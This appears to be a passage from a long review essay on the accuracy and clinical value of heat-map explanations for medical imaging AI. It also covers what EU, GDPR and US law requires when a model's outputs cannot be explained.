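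The most striking result was for support devices, such as tubes and wires. The network detected them almost perfectly, with an AUC of 0.969, yet the brightest point of the map fell on the device only 36 per cent of the time, compared with over 90 per cent for radiologists. Low resolution may explain some of this gap. Saporta and colleagues note that a Grad-CAM map of 14 by 14 cells covers an X-ray of about 2,000 by 2,000 pixels, so each cell is about 143 pixels wide. A map that highlighted exactly one cell around a lesion 70 pixels wide would score only about 0.24 for overlap. The journal version, *Benchmarking saliency methods for chest X-ray interpretation* (2022), confirms that the gap was largest for small findings and complex shapes. *SHAMSUL* (2023) also found that Grad-CAM covered a much broader area of chest X-rays than an expert's annotation.

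Radiologists' gaze may be a fairer comparison for heat maps than the regions they outline. In *Comparing radiologists' gaze and saliency maps generated by interpretability methods*, Bigolin Lanfredi, Arora and colleagues (2021) recorded the eye movements of five radiologists. On one measure, Grad-CAM maps matched the radiologists' gaze about as well as the radiologists matched one another. But the analysis ignored which disease each map was for, so it can't show that a map for pneumonia highlights signs of pneumonia.

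A comparison from 2026, *Explainable active reinforcement deep learning improves lung cancer detection from CT images*, reports much closer agreement. On 912 CT images, Grad-CAM heat maps had an average overlap of 0.72 with lesions that radiologists had outlined, and a hit rate of 0.91, which means the brightest point fell outside the lesion in roughly 80 images. The paper reports only three to five lesions that the maps missed or barely highlighted. These figures can both be true if the rest of the map covered the lesion in most of those 80 images. Outlining a tumour on CT is a different task from outlining ten findings on X-rays, so the higher scores don't show that heat maps have improved.

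The evidence for vision transformers is thinner. In *Evaluating the Explainability of Vision Transformers in Medical Imaging*, Barekatain and Glocker (2025) compared four transformers on blood cell images and breast ultrasound scans. They had no expert markings to check the heat maps against, so they used deletion and insertion curves and their own reading of the maps. Grad-CAM on DINO, a transformer that first learned from unlabelled images, scored best on both datasets, and they judged its maps the most clinically meaningful.

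They also conclude that Grad-CAM consistently beat a gradient-weighted version of attention rollout, but their results don't support this for every model. For the Swin transformer on blood cells, rollout did better than Grad-CAM on both deletion (0.60 against 0.82, where lower is better) and insertion (0.56 against 0.52, where higher is better). Grad-CAM did better on both measures and both datasets only for DINO and DeiT. The study reports no random baseline, which makes the differences between models hard to interpret.

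Barekatain and Glocker suggest that hospitals choosing a model should consider the quality of its explanations as well as its accuracy. On the ultrasound scans, DINO was right 80.8 per cent of the time and Swin 89.7 per cent. A hospital that chose DINO for its heat maps would get about nine more wrong classifications per hundred scans than with Swin. Whether that is worthwhile depends on whether the maps help doctors catch those errors.

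### When a map and an outline disagree

A heat map that matches an expert's outline poorly may still be accurate. Saporta and colleagues describe three situations that would produce the same poor score. The model may rely on something irrelevant, such as a marker on the film, and the map may show this correctly. The model may use the right region while the map highlights the wrong one. Or both the model and the map may be wrong. They call the second case the nightmare scenario, since a bad map might lead a hospital to reject a sound model.

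A fourth possibility is that neither the network nor the map is wrong, because the network is using valid evidence outside the outline. *Algorithmic transparency and interpretability measures improve radiologists’ performance in BI-RADS 4 classification* tested heat maps on suspicious breast lesions. The network responded mostly to the border between the tumour and the surrounding tissue, while the radiologists concentrated on the lesion itself and found the maps unintuitive at first. A tumour's border may well be informative, so the mismatch is no reason to reject the network or the map.

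The tests in the previous section can tell these cases apart. For example, painting over the tubes in a set of X-rays would show whether the network used them to detect support devices.

Even an accurate heat map leaves doctors to work out which feature the network responded to, and they can reach different conclusions about the same area. *Using Occlusion-Based Saliency Maps to Explain an Artificial Intelligence Tool* asked radiologists to name the main feature in the areas that occlusion maps had highlighted on lung screening scans. The radiologists who annotated an area all agreed on its main feature, such as a nodule or a vessel, in only 5 of 41 areas.

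### Decisions with and without explanations

In 2023, Jabbour and colleagues published a randomised experiment in *JAMA* in which image explanations had a good chance of proving useful. In the study, 457 hospital physicians, nurse practitioners and physician assistants from 13 US states read descriptions of patients with acute respiratory failure, including chest X-rays, and judged how likely pneumonia, heart failure or chronic lung disease was to be the cause. They judged two cases without AI and six with it. Three of the six predictions came from a standard model and three from a systematically biased one. About half of the participants also saw image-based explanations.

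The University of Michigan's *Clinicians could be fooled by biased AI, despite explanations* reports that the explanations showed the biased models using irrelevant information, such as low bone density in patients over 80. Readers therefore had a way to notice the bias, and if image explanations help doctors reject bad advice, they should have helped here.

Without AI, the clinicians were right 73.0 per cent of the time. Biased AI predictions lowered their accuracy by 11.3 percentage points, or by 9.1 points when the predictions came with explanations. The estimated benefit of the explanations was 2.3 points, with a 95 per cent confidence interval from −2.7 to 7.2. The experiment therefore did not show that explanations protect against biased advice, though it did not rule out a useful effect. Even a benefit of 7.2 points would have left the clinicians about 4 points less accurate than they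 were without AI.

The software that drew the maps may not be to blame, since a study of mammograms had a similar result with maps drawn by a senior radiologist. Rezazade Mehrizi, Mol and colleagues (2023), in *The impact of AI suggestions on radiologists' decisions*, showed 15 mammograms to 92 radiologists, who rated each breast for suspicion of cancer. The researchers deliberately made 8 of the supposed AI's 30 suggested ratings wrong. They randomly assigned some of the radiologists to see the suggestions alone, with a heat map, or with a heat map and a list of the features behind the suggestion. The radiologists followed right and wrong suggestions alike, whichever explanation they could see. They had to click a button to open the heat map, as they might in practice, so some of them may not have looked at it.

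Other experiments have found small benefits. In 2025, *Dermatologist-like explainable AI enhances melanoma diagnosis accuracy* reported that 76 dermatologists averaged 79.9 per cent balanced accuracy (the mean of sensitivity and specificity) with AI predictions alone and 82.7 per cent when explanations were added. With the explanations, 34 dermatologists improved, 20 did worse and 22 did not change.

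The largest collection of such evidence is *Which explainable AI methods in medical imaging are clinically impactful?* (Ud Din, Kemna and colleagues, 2026), a systematic review of 51 studies with 861 participants. The studies differed too much for a meta-analysis, and the reviewers rated only eight at low risk of bias. In one of these eight, 35 neurosurgeons read 25 brain MRI scans without AI, then with AI, then with AI and a gradient-based heat map. Their accuracy rose from 82.5 to 87.7 per cent with AI and to 88.5 per cent with the heat map added, but the second increase was not statistically significant. When the heat map prompted a surgeon to change a decision, the change was wrong 31 per cent of the time.

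The table shows the effect of adding explanations to AI advice in these experiments. The first two rows start from the baseline of 73.0 per cent in Jabbour and colleagues' study and apply the changes they reported.

| Participants and model | AI alone | AI with explanation | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| 457 hospital clinicians, standard model | 75.9% | 77.4% | 1.5 points |
| The same clinicians, biased model | 61.7% | 63.9% | 2.3 points after rounding, not significant |
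| 35 neurosurgeons | 87.7% | 88.5% | 0.8 points, not significant |
| 76 dermatologists | 79.9% | 82.7% | 2.8 points (p = 0.013) |

On the tasks researchers have tested, clinicians without a heat map therefore seem to lose 0 to about 3 percentage points of accuracy. The quality of the AI's advice matters more. In the study by Jabbour and colleagues, clinicians' accuracy differed by about 14 points between the standard and biased models, while explanations changed it by about 2.

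The CT study with 912 images reports a larger benefit. Three radiologists raised their accuracy from 96.7 to 99.9 per cent with Grad-CAM and read about a quarter faster. But they always read the scans without maps first, so they had already seen every image when the maps appeared. Some or all of the gain could come from seeing the images a second time.

Results from working hospitals are mixed. Ud Din and colleagues describe a system that showed Grad-CAM maps to 45 emergency physicians as they read chest X-rays for COVID-19. The model was accurate, but the physicians did not change their diagnoses. Another study, across three centres, reported a significant improvement in diagnosis.

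Some evidence favours explanations as a safeguard. *Human-AI Collaboration in Healthcare*, a scoping review from 2026, describes an experiment that gave clinicians both correct and incorrect recommendations. Those who saw explanations were better overall at accepting the correct ones and rejecting the incorrect ones. *Explainable AI decision support improves accuracy during telehealth strep throat screening* also found that explanations raised accuracy, but all the advice in that study was correct, so explanations that only made people more compliant would have produced the same result.

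### What clinicians ask for and what changes their decisions

Clinicians mostly respond favourably when researchers ask them about explanations. The table below gives the counts from Ud Din and colleagues' review, limited to studies that measured each outcome directly.

| Outcome | Studies | Positive | Mixed | No effect | Negative |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clinicians understood the explanation | 33 | 25 | 6 | 0 | 2 |
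| Trust or confidence | 33 | 24 | 7 | 1 | 1 |
| Diagnostic decisions | 34 | 23 | 6 | 4 | 1 |
| Perceived usefulness | 22 | 20 | 2 | 0 | 0 |
| Protection against wrong advice | 6 | 2 | 1 | 1 | 2 |

The row for diagnostic decisions is too favourable. The review cites the neurosurgeons' rise from 82.5 to 88.5 per cent as an example of a positive effect, but nearly all of that rise came from the AI's predictions, not the heat map. Counting studies also gives a test with four clinicians the same weight as one with forty, and the median study had ten.

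Explanations can increase clinicians' trust in an AI without making their decisions safer. In a study of ten clinicians, SHAP was the favourite explanation in 58 per cent of cases, but the clinicians accepted 86 per cent of the AI's predictions whichever explanation they saw. Ud Din and colleagues cite this as a sign of uncritical acceptance, and in one passage they write that the 86 per cent applied even when the AI's classification was deliberately wrong. In another study, of six clinicians, explanations raised confidence in both correct and incorrect predictions.

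Clinicians may also overestimate how well they understand an explanation. When 27 ophthalmologists rated their own understanding of six kinds of output, they often rated it too highly. In a survey, 97 clinicians rated Grad-CAM highly for clarity and trust, but the survey did not measure whether anyone diagnosed better. Among 28 clinicians who assessed breast cancer cases, more detailed explanations were harder to understand, left trust unchanged and reduced accuracy. So a hospital that chose its explanations by survey could easily choose ones that make no difference, or that make wrong advice more persuasive.

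### Validation or explanation

The philosopher Alex John London, and separately Ghassemi and colleagues, argue that validating a system matters more than explaining its individual outputs. Similarly, doctors already prescribe some drugs because trials showed a benefit, even though nobody fully understands how the drugs work.

Li and colleagues can't explain why the lung cancer model from earlier gives a tumour a high score that contradicts the frozen section, but they can tell the surgeon that 59 per cent of such tumours in their study were high-risk. With only 56 such patients, the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 46 to 72 per cent. A heat map would improve on that figure only if it helped her tell which of these tumours were high-risk, and nobody has shown that it would.

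One reply is that validation can miss a shortcut. Suppose a model is right 50 per cent of the time for a group that makes up a tenth of patients, and 90 per cent of the time for everyone else. Its overall accuracy is 86 per cent, which might look acceptable. Testing the group separately would reveal the problem, but only if someone thought to do it. An explanation might reveal a problem nobody had suspected, as Grad-CAM did for the classifier that told doctors from nurses by their faces and hair.

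Developers can use heat maps in this way on hundreds of images at once. In *Segmentation-Free 3D Deep Learning for CT-Based Chronic Rhinosinusitis Classification*, Dalena, Scagni and colleagues (2026) trained a network to distinguish patients with sinus inflammation, with or without nasal polyps, from patients with an unrelated eye disease. In 38 of 155 test scans, the map peaked outside the patient's estimated outline. The air around a head contains no sign of sinus disease, so either the network was using something irrelevant or the map was wrong.

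The maps alone can't show whether the background affected the diagnosis. Dalena and colleagues used HiResCAM because Grad-CAM gave a usable map in only 1 of 30 trial cases. But their network has two dense layers after its last feature map, so the proof that HiResCAM is exact does not apply. Replacing everything outside the patient with uniform air and running the network on the edited scans would show whether the diagnosis changes. This test doesn't require a heat map, though in this case the maps gave the reason to run it.

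The experiments with clinicians show that a doctor with one patient and one map often fails to notice a shortcut or act on it. A developer who sees a quarter of the maps peak in empty air has much stronger evidence and more time to investigate, so the experiments do not count against this use of heat maps. Losing heat maps may therefore matter more to the people who build and audit a system than to the clinician who uses it.

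Others argue that doctors need explanations to contest a result. The studies by Jabbour and Rezazade Mehrizi give this claim little support when the explanation is an image and the decision is quick. They do not cover slower disputes, such as when a second specialist or a court examines a decision after a patient has been harmed. Someone with days to study one case and permission to run the model on altered scans might learn much more from an explanation.

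Patients may also want reasons. A man about to lose a lobe of his lung can reasonably ask why, and a percentage may not satisfy him. The experiments studied clinicians, so they do not bear on this claim, and Ud Din and colleagues note that effects on patients are almost entirely unmeasured. The experiments also do not prove that London and Ghassemi are right, since none compared hospitals that relied on validation with hospitals that relied on explanation.

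One compromise, from a review cited in *AI agents in Alzheimer's disease management*, is to tolerate accurate but opaque systems in low-risk screening and require a full justification for high-risk interventions. This fits what most people feel they are owed. As a safety measure, however, it depends on explanations helping clinicians catch serious errors, and so far explanations have not done this reliably.

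### What a clinician can use without a heat map

*Artificial Intelligence in Healthcare*, a 2026 review, argues that clinicians need to know a system's intended use, limitations, uncertainty and supporting evidence to decide whether to trust, check or reject its output. A hospital can supply all of this information even for a model that nobody can visualise. The evidence that each kind of information improves decisions varies, and for some kinds there is none.

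Performance figures for different groups of patients are the most basic. The sinus model has an average AUC of 0.88, but its AUC is 0.96 for separating the eye patients from everyone else and only 0.70 for separating the two kinds of sinus disease. It recognised 14 of the 31 patients with polyps. A surgeon who saw only the average might trust the model on a task it does badly. Dalena and colleagues also tested men and women separately, because they suspected that the network might be using sex as a shortcut. No trial cited here tested whether clinicians decide better when they see such a breakdown. *Responsible artificial intelligence in medical imaging*, another review from 2026, finds that studies of fairness and uncertainty remain sparse compared with studies of explanation.

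Some experimental evidence supports telling clinicians how certain a model is. In the study of suspicious breast lesions, a heat map alone did not improve the radiologists' accuracy, but a heat map together with the model's certainty raised it by 2.8 per cent. The model's certainty also had the most influence on whether a radiologist changed a diagnosis. The study appears to have been small, and it did not report the effect of certainty without a heat map.

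That influence is useful only if the certainty is calibrated, meaning that the model is right in about 80 per cent of the cases where it reports 80 per cent certainty. A network's raw probabilities are often poorly calibrated, and a confident error could be very persuasive. A hospital can check calibration using past cases, without access to the network's internals. For example, it could collect 200 scans that scored between 75 and 85 per cent and count how many patients had the disease.

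Some evidence also supports showing clinicians similar scans from earlier patients whose diagnosis is known, instead of colouring the new scan. In one experiment in Ud Din and colleagues' review, seeing similar cases raised the accuracy of 16 clinicians from 78.8 to 80.9 per cent. In another, ten clinicians saw evidence both for and against a diagnosis. Their accuracy improved, and their trust in the AI matched its reliability more closely. These were the only two of the six safety studies with a positive result. Ud Din and colleagues suggest that comparing cases makes clinicians think actively, whereas a coloured region encourages them to look and agree.

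The evidence for example-based explanations is weaker than the review's summary implies. In the strongest study, the 118 participants preferred counterfactual images (altered versions of a picture that would have changed the model's answer) to LIME and relevance propagation, but they were not experts. A person may also find a retrieved case similar even though it isn't similar in any way the network uses. Comparison cases are therefore best understood as extra evidence about the patient, not as an account of what the model computed.

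Input checks can show a clinician whether the validation results apply to a patient. Dalena and colleagues kept 776 examinations and excluded 350, for reasons that included an age under 18, poor image quality and scans that did not cover all of the sinuses. Their accuracy figures therefore don't measure how the model performs on such patients. A simple program, or a technician with a checklist, could stop the model from giving a result for a child or an incomplete scan. None of the experiments described here tested whether such checks reduce errors in practice, but the case for them doesn't depend on how clinicians respond to advice, because the system would give no advice when a scan failed the check.

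Finally, clinicians can disregard the output. The emergency physicians who saw Grad-CAM maps did so even though the model was accurate, so they may have missed some benefit. The radiologists in the mammogram study could also have ignored the suggestions, but they often followed incorrect ones.

When doctors see a model's output may matter more than what they are formally permitted to do with it. Rezazade Mehrizi and colleagues review earlier research on computer-aided detection, an older technology that marks suspicious areas on mammograms. Radiologists who saw the marks while reading worked faster but missed more, and a poor system harmed their performance significantly. A clinic could ask its doctors to record their own diagnosis before they open the model's output, so that they can compare the two.

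## What laws and regulators require when a system cannot be explained

The laws below differ in what someone must explain and to whom. Most of them would not require an account of what the network computed, and none names Grad-CAM, SHAP or any other tool described so far.

| Rule | What it requires | Who receives it | Does it cover a model that reads scans? |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, Article 13 | Enough transparency for users to interpret the output, plus instructions | The hospital or other user | Usually, from August 2028 |
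| EU AI Act, Article 14 | The means to oversee the system | The people who oversee it | Usually, from August 2028 |
| EU AI Act, Article 86 | The system's role and the main elements of a decision | The person affected | Generally not |
| EU data protection law | Meaningful information about the logic of an automated decision | The person affected | Only if the decision is in effect automated |
| US test for decision-support software | A basis that the clinician can independently review | The clinician | No, because such a model is a medical device anyway |
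| US credit rules | The specific main reasons for a refusal | The applicant | No |

### The European AI Act

The AI Act's heaviest duties apply to systems it classes as high-risk. The Act divides these duties between the provider, who develops or sells the system, and the deployer, such as a hospital that uses it.

According to the European Commission's *Article 13* page, which gives the text as it stood on 27 July 2026, providers must design high-risk systems so that deployers can interpret the output and use it appropriately. They must also supply instructions that state the intended purpose, the tested accuracy, and known circumstances that could reduce accuracy or cause harm. The instructions must also, "where applicable", describe the system's technical capability to provide information relevant to explaining its output and include information that helps deployers interpret that output.

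The difference between "interpret" and "explain" may decide whether an unexplainable system can comply. A surgeon can interpret a score of 0.62 from the lung cancer model without knowing what in the scan produced it, if the instructions tell her that 0.40 or more counts as high risk and how often tumours in that range turned out to be dangerous. The Act's duty on interpretation is unqualified, while its item on explanation applies only "where applicable". On a literal reading, a provider with no explanation tool can comply if the instructions are good enough. The opposite reading is that nobody can use a score appropriately without some idea of its cause, especially when it contradicts other evidence. Courts have not had to choose between these readings because the article does not yet apply.

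Article 14 covers human oversight. According to the European Commission's *Article 14* page, the people who oversee a system must be able to understand its limits, stay aware that they may rely on it too much, interpret its output correctly, disregard that output, and stop the system. The text mentions "the interpretation tools and methods available" only as an example of what to take into account when interpreting the output.

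A developer's claim that a model is incompatible with available explanation tools would depend on what "available" means. If it covers only the tools supplied with the product, the developer could make the claim true by supplying none. If it covers any existing method, the claim will rarely succeed, because anyone who can run the model on altered inputs can use occlusion.

The Act also lets a provider build oversight measures into the system "when technically feasible", specify measures for the deployer to carry out, or do both. A provider that cannot feasibly build a measure in must therefore still provide for oversight. For example, the provider of an opaque model that reads scans could require a second radiologist to read every scan the model classifies as negative. This would satisfy more of Article 14 than a heat map would, because clinicians in the experiments often followed wrong advice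 even when they were shown an explanation.

### The Act and the rules for medical devices

Medical devices have their own EU regulation, under which private organisations called notified bodies certify all but the lowest-risk products. The Medical Device Coordination Group's *MDCG 2025-6* (2025) explains how this regulation and the AI Act apply together. An AI system that is itself a medical device is high-risk under the AI Act if a notified body must assess it. This covers devices in classes IIa, IIb and III, which generally include software that informs diagnosis.

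Devices that a hospital makes and uses in-house are not high-risk under this test. A European hospital that built the lung cancer model for its own patients might therefore not have to comply with Articles 13 and 14, but a company that sold it the same model would, even though the patients would face the same uncertainty either way.

The guidance is stricter than the Act's wording. It calls transparency and explainability "binding obligations" and says manufacturers should ensure that deployers can understand the AI's logic, limitations and behaviour. It lists "interpretation tools" among the means of doing this, without naming any, and omits the Act's qualifier "where applicable". The guidance states that it is not legally binding and that only the Court of Justice can give a binding interpretation. But it is written partly for notified bodies, so a manufacturer without an explanation tool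 may have to argue with the organisation that certifies its product over whether one is required.

Under the same guidance, manufacturers should control a risk first by making the design itself safe, then by adding protective measures such as alarms, and last by giving users information. A heat map is arguably information, so it ranks last. Input checks that stop a model from reading an unsuitable scan would rank higher.

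None of this binds a manufacturer yet, because the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), known as the Digital Omnibus, postponed the high-risk rules. They apply from 2 December 2027 to systems in the areas listed in Annex III, such as credit scoring and recruitment, and from 2 August 2028 to AI in products covered by the safety laws listed in Annex I. Medical devices belong to the second group, and the European Commission's *Timeline for the Implementation of the EU AI Act* confirms the later date for that group.

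Industry associations tried to have medical devices exempted from these rules so that only device law would apply. The European Parliament proposed a change to that effect, but the final agreement left it out, according to the law firm Taylor Wessing's *AI-enabled medical devices and IVDs confirmed as high-risk*. The trade body MedTech Europe (2026) complained that industrial AI had received an exemption and medical devices had not.

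The rules could still change. The Petrie-Flom Center at Harvard describes a separate Commission proposal of December 2025 that would exempt medical devices from the Act's high-risk requirements but let the Commission impose specific ones later. The Omnibus also lets the Commission limit particular duties where device law already gives equivalent protection. So a manufacturer planning a product for 2028 can't be sure that Article 13 will apply to it.

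A manufacturer that has lawfully sold one unit of a system before the rules apply may also keep selling identical units without meeting them, until it significantly changes the design. An opaque model launched in July 2028 could therefore stay on sale for years, although systems intended for public authorities, which may include some sold to public hospitals, must comply by 2 August 2030 in any case. If adding an explanation tool counted as a significant change, this concession would discourage manufacturers from adding one.

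### The right to an explanation of a decision

Articles 13 and 14 protect patients only indirectly, through the hospital, but Article 86 gives the affected person a right to an explanation. According to the European Commission's *Article 86* page, the right applies when a deployer relied on a high-risk system for a decision with legal or similarly significant effects on someone, and that person considers the effects harmful to their health, safety or fundamental rights. They can then demand that the deployer give "clear and meaningful explanations" of the AI's role in the decision-making procedure and the main elements of the decision.

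The right under Article 86 covers only the systems listed in Annex III, except those that manage critical infrastructure. Other laws can restrict it, and it does not apply where EU law already provides the same right. A system that reads scans is high-risk because it is a medical device, not because Annex III lists it, so the man about to lose a lobe of his lung generally does not have this right. A patient given low priority by an emergency triage system might have it, because Annex III includes such systems.

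When the right applies, the explanation it requires depends on how much the system contributed to the decision. If a loan officer considered a credit score alongside an interview and a business plan, she can describe the main elements of the decision without looking inside the model. If she simply followed the score, the reasons for the score are arguably the main elements, and a deployer who can't supply them can explain little of the decision. In *Consumers' right to explanation under AI decision-making* (2026), the consumer organisation BEUC argues for the more demanding version, in which the explanation must enable people to challenge the decision effectively. AlgoSoc, a research group, expects the right to have limited practical effect alongside the one in data protection law.

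It is also unclear whether anyone can use the right today. The Austrian Social Ministry's *Enlightenment 4.0* (2025) gave 2 August 2026 as the right's starting date. The Omnibus did not postpone Article 86, but it did postpone the section that determines which systems count as high-risk. A bank could therefore argue that no system counts as high-risk before December 2027. A customer could reply that Article 86 refers directly to the list in Annex III, which already exists.

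### Dun & Bradstreet Austria

The older right comes from the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), which entitles people to "meaningful information about the logic involved" in certain automated decisions about them. The Court of Justice of the European Union interpreted this right in *CK v Magistrat der Stadt Wien* (2025). According to SCL's *CJEU rules that data subjects are entitled to explanations* (2025), an Austrian mobile phone company had refused a customer a contract worth €10 a month because an automated assessment by Dun & Bradstreet Austria rated her credit as insufficient.

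According to the Court of Justice of the European Union's press release *Automated credit assessment* (2025), the explanation must enable the person assessed to understand and challenge the decision. That person is entitled to an account of "the procedure and principles actually applied", according to Mondaq's *CJEU issues judgment on balancing the right of access*. Handing over a complex formula would not be enough, because it is not concise and intelligible. The legal site datenrecht.ch adds that a detailed description of every step fails for the same reason.

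This standard requires an explanation to be both faithful to the model and useful to the customer. A printout of a network's weights would be perfectly faithful but useless to her. She might be satisfied with a plausible account that didn't match how the network reached its decision, but that account would not describe the principles "actually applied". A company that relied on a surrogate model, such as one produced by LIME, would need evidence that the surrogate closely matched the original model for this customer.

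The judgment also suggests that it could be enough to tell a person how far different personal data would have changed the result. In an invented example, the company might tell her that she would have passed with a monthly income of €2,400 instead of €1,900. Anyone who can run the model can find this out by changing the input and running it again, so a complicated architecture is a poor excuse for not explaining a credit decision. The approach suits medical scans less well, because a patient can't do much with the knowledge that a different patch of pixels would have changed the score.

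A trade secret does not justify a blanket refusal either. A company that claims one must give the protected information to the regulator or the court, which weighs the interests and decides how much the person may see.

The right to an explanation mainly concerns decisions made without meaningful human involvement, so it normally doesn't cover a decision a surgeon makes using her own judgment. But in a 2023 case about the German credit agency SCHUFA, the Court held that producing a score can itself be an automated decision if the recipient draws strongly on it. A clinic that almost always followed its model might therefore owe its patients an explanation, even if a doctor signed every decision.

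### When a lack of explanation changes the legal category

In the United States, the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) regulates software as a medical device if its purpose is to diagnose or treat disease. In June 2024 the FDA, with its Canadian and British counterparts, published transparency principles for devices that use machine learning. They recommend telling users about a device's purpose, development, performance and, "when available", its logic. The principles are not binding, and they allow for the possibility that the logic may be unavailable. The FDA's January 2025 draft guidance on AI-enabled devices recommends a plain description of inputs, outputs, limitations and performance, including performance in different patient groups, which is roughly the information clinicians can use without a heat map.

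The binding rules for imaging software focus on results. For software that helps radiologists characterise lesions suspicious for cancer, federal regulation requires a detailed description of the algorithm and evidence that radiologists perform better with it than without it. A developer can meet both requirements without explaining any individual output.

Explanation matters much more for software that does not analyse images. In the 21st Century Cures Act of 2016, Congress excluded some decision-support software from the definition of a device. Such software must meet four conditions:

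- It does not acquire, process or analyse a medical image, or a signal or pattern from a diagnostic test or monitoring equipment.
- It displays or analyses medical information, such as a patient's records or clinical guidelines.
- It supports or makes recommendations to a health professional.
- It enables the professional to independently review the basis for the recommendations, so that she does not rely primarily on them.

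Suppose two hypothetical programs recommend a dose of blood thinner from a patient's age, weight and kidney function. The first shows the dosing guideline and the table row it used. A doctor can check the recommendation, so the program can fall outside medical device law and reach hospitals without FDA review. The second runs the same three numbers through a neural network and displays "reduce dose". If the doctor can't review the basis for that recommendation, the program is legally a medical device, and its developer may need FDA authorisation to sell it.

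The FDA finalised its guidance on this test in 2022 and revised it in January 2026. The 2022 text recommends describing the algorithm's logic in plain language, along with the data behind it and the results of validation studies. Much of that describes the model in general, so a doctor could read it all and still be unable to check an individual recommendation from a deep network. The statute also doesn't specify that the displayed basis for a recommendation must reflect how the model produced it. A developer could attach a convincing surrogate explanation to an opaque network and argue that the doctor can now review the recommendation. If the FDA accepted that argument without testing the explanation, a plausible explanation would be enough to exempt the software from regulation as a medical device.

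None of this affects the lung cancer model, which analyses CT scans and so fails the first condition. It would still be a device even if it had a perfect heat map.

### The duty to give reasons for refusing credit

US credit law is much stricter about opaque models. Under the Equal Credit Opportunity Act and its implementing rule, Regulation B, a lender that refuses an application must give the specific main reasons or tell the applicant how to get them. The lender cannot just say that the applicant failed its internal standards or did not reach a qualifying score. The official commentary also requires the reasons to be faithful, meaning that they must accurately describe the factors the lender actually considered.

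The commentary comes closer than the other rules to prescribing a calculation. A lender using a credit-scoring system may compare the applicant's points for each factor with the average for, say, all applicants, and report the factors with the largest shortfalls. If an applicant has 10 points for income against an average of 30, and 25 for payment history against an average of 28, income is the main reason. The method works because a traditional scorecard is an additive model, with separate points for each factor. A deep network does not assign points to factors, so a lender has to estimate them with an attribution method, and the theorems about additive explanations then matter in practice.

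In a 2022 circular on complex algorithms, the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB) took the position that a lender cannot excuse a missing or vague reason for refusing credit by saying its technology is too complicated or opaque to understand. The CFPB also warned that post hoc explanations are approximations, and that lenders must be able to validate their accuracy, which may be impossible for less interpretable models. Under this reading, a lender cannot lawfully refuse people credit using a model whose refusals it cannot explain.

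The circular is weak authority on its own. The CFPB withdrew 67 guidance documents in a single notice in May 2025, so anyone relying on the circular would need to check its current status. The duty to give specific reasons doesn't depend on the circular, because the statute and Regulation B already impose it and make no exception for complex models.

Explanations are easier to require in credit than in radiology. The inputs to a credit decision are named quantities like income and debt, simple scorecards existed long before neural networks, and a refused applicant can often apply elsewhere. A ban on unexplained refusals would at most make a lender's decisions somewhat less accurate, while a ban on unexplained diagnoses could prevent a hospital patient from getting a correct one.

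### What authorised devices disclose

The public documents on authorised medical devices often lack information more basic than an explanation. *Benefit-Risk Reporting for FDA-Cleared Artificial Intelligence–Enabled Medical Devices* (John Lin and colleagues, 2025) examined the FDA's summaries for 691 devices and found that 46.7 per cent gave no study design, 53.3 per cent no training sample size and 95.5 per cent no demographic information. In Europe, *A trustworthy AI reality-check* (2024) scored the public documentation of 14 certified radiology products for transparency and found a median score of 29 per cent.

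Better heat maps would not fill these gaps. A hospital needs to know whether a model was tested on women over 70 more urgently than it needs to know which pixels influenced its output. Regulators may have seen information that is missing from the public record, since a manufacturer may submit much more than the FDA publishes. But a hospital choosing a product usually has only what the FDA publishes and whatever the vendor is willing to add.

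It is unclear whether any regulator has refused or restricted a device because nobody could explain its output. These reviews report no such case, but they were very unlikely to find one because they covered devices already on the market, and the FDA does not generally publish the applications it rejects.

### What a regulator can do when a developer pleads incompatibility

The easiest response for a regulator is to ask for proof. A developer who claims that no tool can explain its network would have to identify the obstacle and run tests like those described earlier. The software obstacle that the lung cancer team reported would probably not be enough to support that claim. The request would therefore separate removable obstacles from the few that follow from the network's design.

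A developer asked to prove that an explanation method fails could easily produce that failure, for example by choosing an unstable software implementation of Grad-CAM or a layer where the gradient is zero. No regulator has published the score a method must reach to pass, either. A demand for such proof is therefore worth little unless the tester, preferably someone other than the developer, fixes the settings in advance.

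Query access lets outside examiners send inputs to a system and record its outputs without seeing its weights or source code, so the developer keeps most of its secrets. If the system diagnoses patients from scans, examiners could cover parts of a scan, add a hospital's marker to the corner, or replace the part of the image that shows air around the patient, and see whether the diagnosis changes. They could also try cases that the developer never thought of, which a fixed set of test results doesn't allow.

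Query access has weaknesses too. Someone who collects enough answers can train a copy of the model, so examiners would need confidentiality rules and limits on use. The version they test may differ from the one in hospitals unless the developer has to certify that they are the same. Queries can show that a marker changes the output, but they can't prove that no other irrelevant feature does.

The European Union's Omnibus regulation already lets the AI Office, the Commission's own AI regulator, order companies to provide "access to, and explanations relating to" the AI systems it directly supervises. The office may also appoint independent experts and auditors, and impose daily penalties on companies that obstruct an investigation. These powers cover only the systems it directly supervises, so they exclude most medical devices, which national authorities supervise. Still, the provision shows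 that lawmakers consider compulsory access workable.

A regulator could also rely on performance instead of explanation, and monitor the system after it goes on sale. London and Ghassemi favour this approach, and it fits the results of the experiments with clinicians. It treats every architecture alike and measures what patients care about most.

Monitoring is slow at a single hospital, however. Suppose a hospital removes 50 high-risk lung tumours a year and the model's true sensitivity is 82 per cent. The standard error of one year's estimate is

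$$\sqrt{\frac{0.82\times 0.18}{50}}\approx 0.054,$$

so chance alone could easily move the result by 10 points in either direction. A real fall to 72 per cent could go unnoticed for years. With 1,000 tumours from many hospitals, the standard error is 1.2 points and such a fall would be obvious. Monitoring therefore depends on hospitals pooling their results. It also depends on someone learning the right answer, which pathology provides for a tumour that surgeons remove, but which may take years for a cancer that a screening programme missed. And the regulator would have to require separate figures for different groups of patients, because a pooled average can hide a shortcut.

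A regulator could also limit what hospitals may do with the output. For example, it could let the lung cancer model prompt a second look at a tumour, but not settle the choice of operation. This limits the harm from an unexplained error and leaves the hospital free to gather more evidence, but patients lose whatever benefit the forbidden use would have brought. If a second look by other means could not confirm the danger, a strict limit would fail most of the patients whose high-risk tumours only the model caught, though it would also spare some of those whom the model flagged wrongly. Limits are also hard to enforce, because a surgeon who has seen a score of 0.95 can't forget it, even if the label forbids her to use it when choosing the operation.

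### Requiring an interpretable design

The most demanding response to a system that cannot be explained is to require a model that people can understand by design. The computer scientist Cynthia Rudin made the best-known case for this in *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions and Use Interpretable Models Instead* (2019). She argues that a simple explanation of a complex model must be wrong somewhere, because if it matched the model everywhere, we wouldn't need the model. If the explanation is wrong for one case in ten, a user who doesn't know which case that is can't fully trust it for any case.

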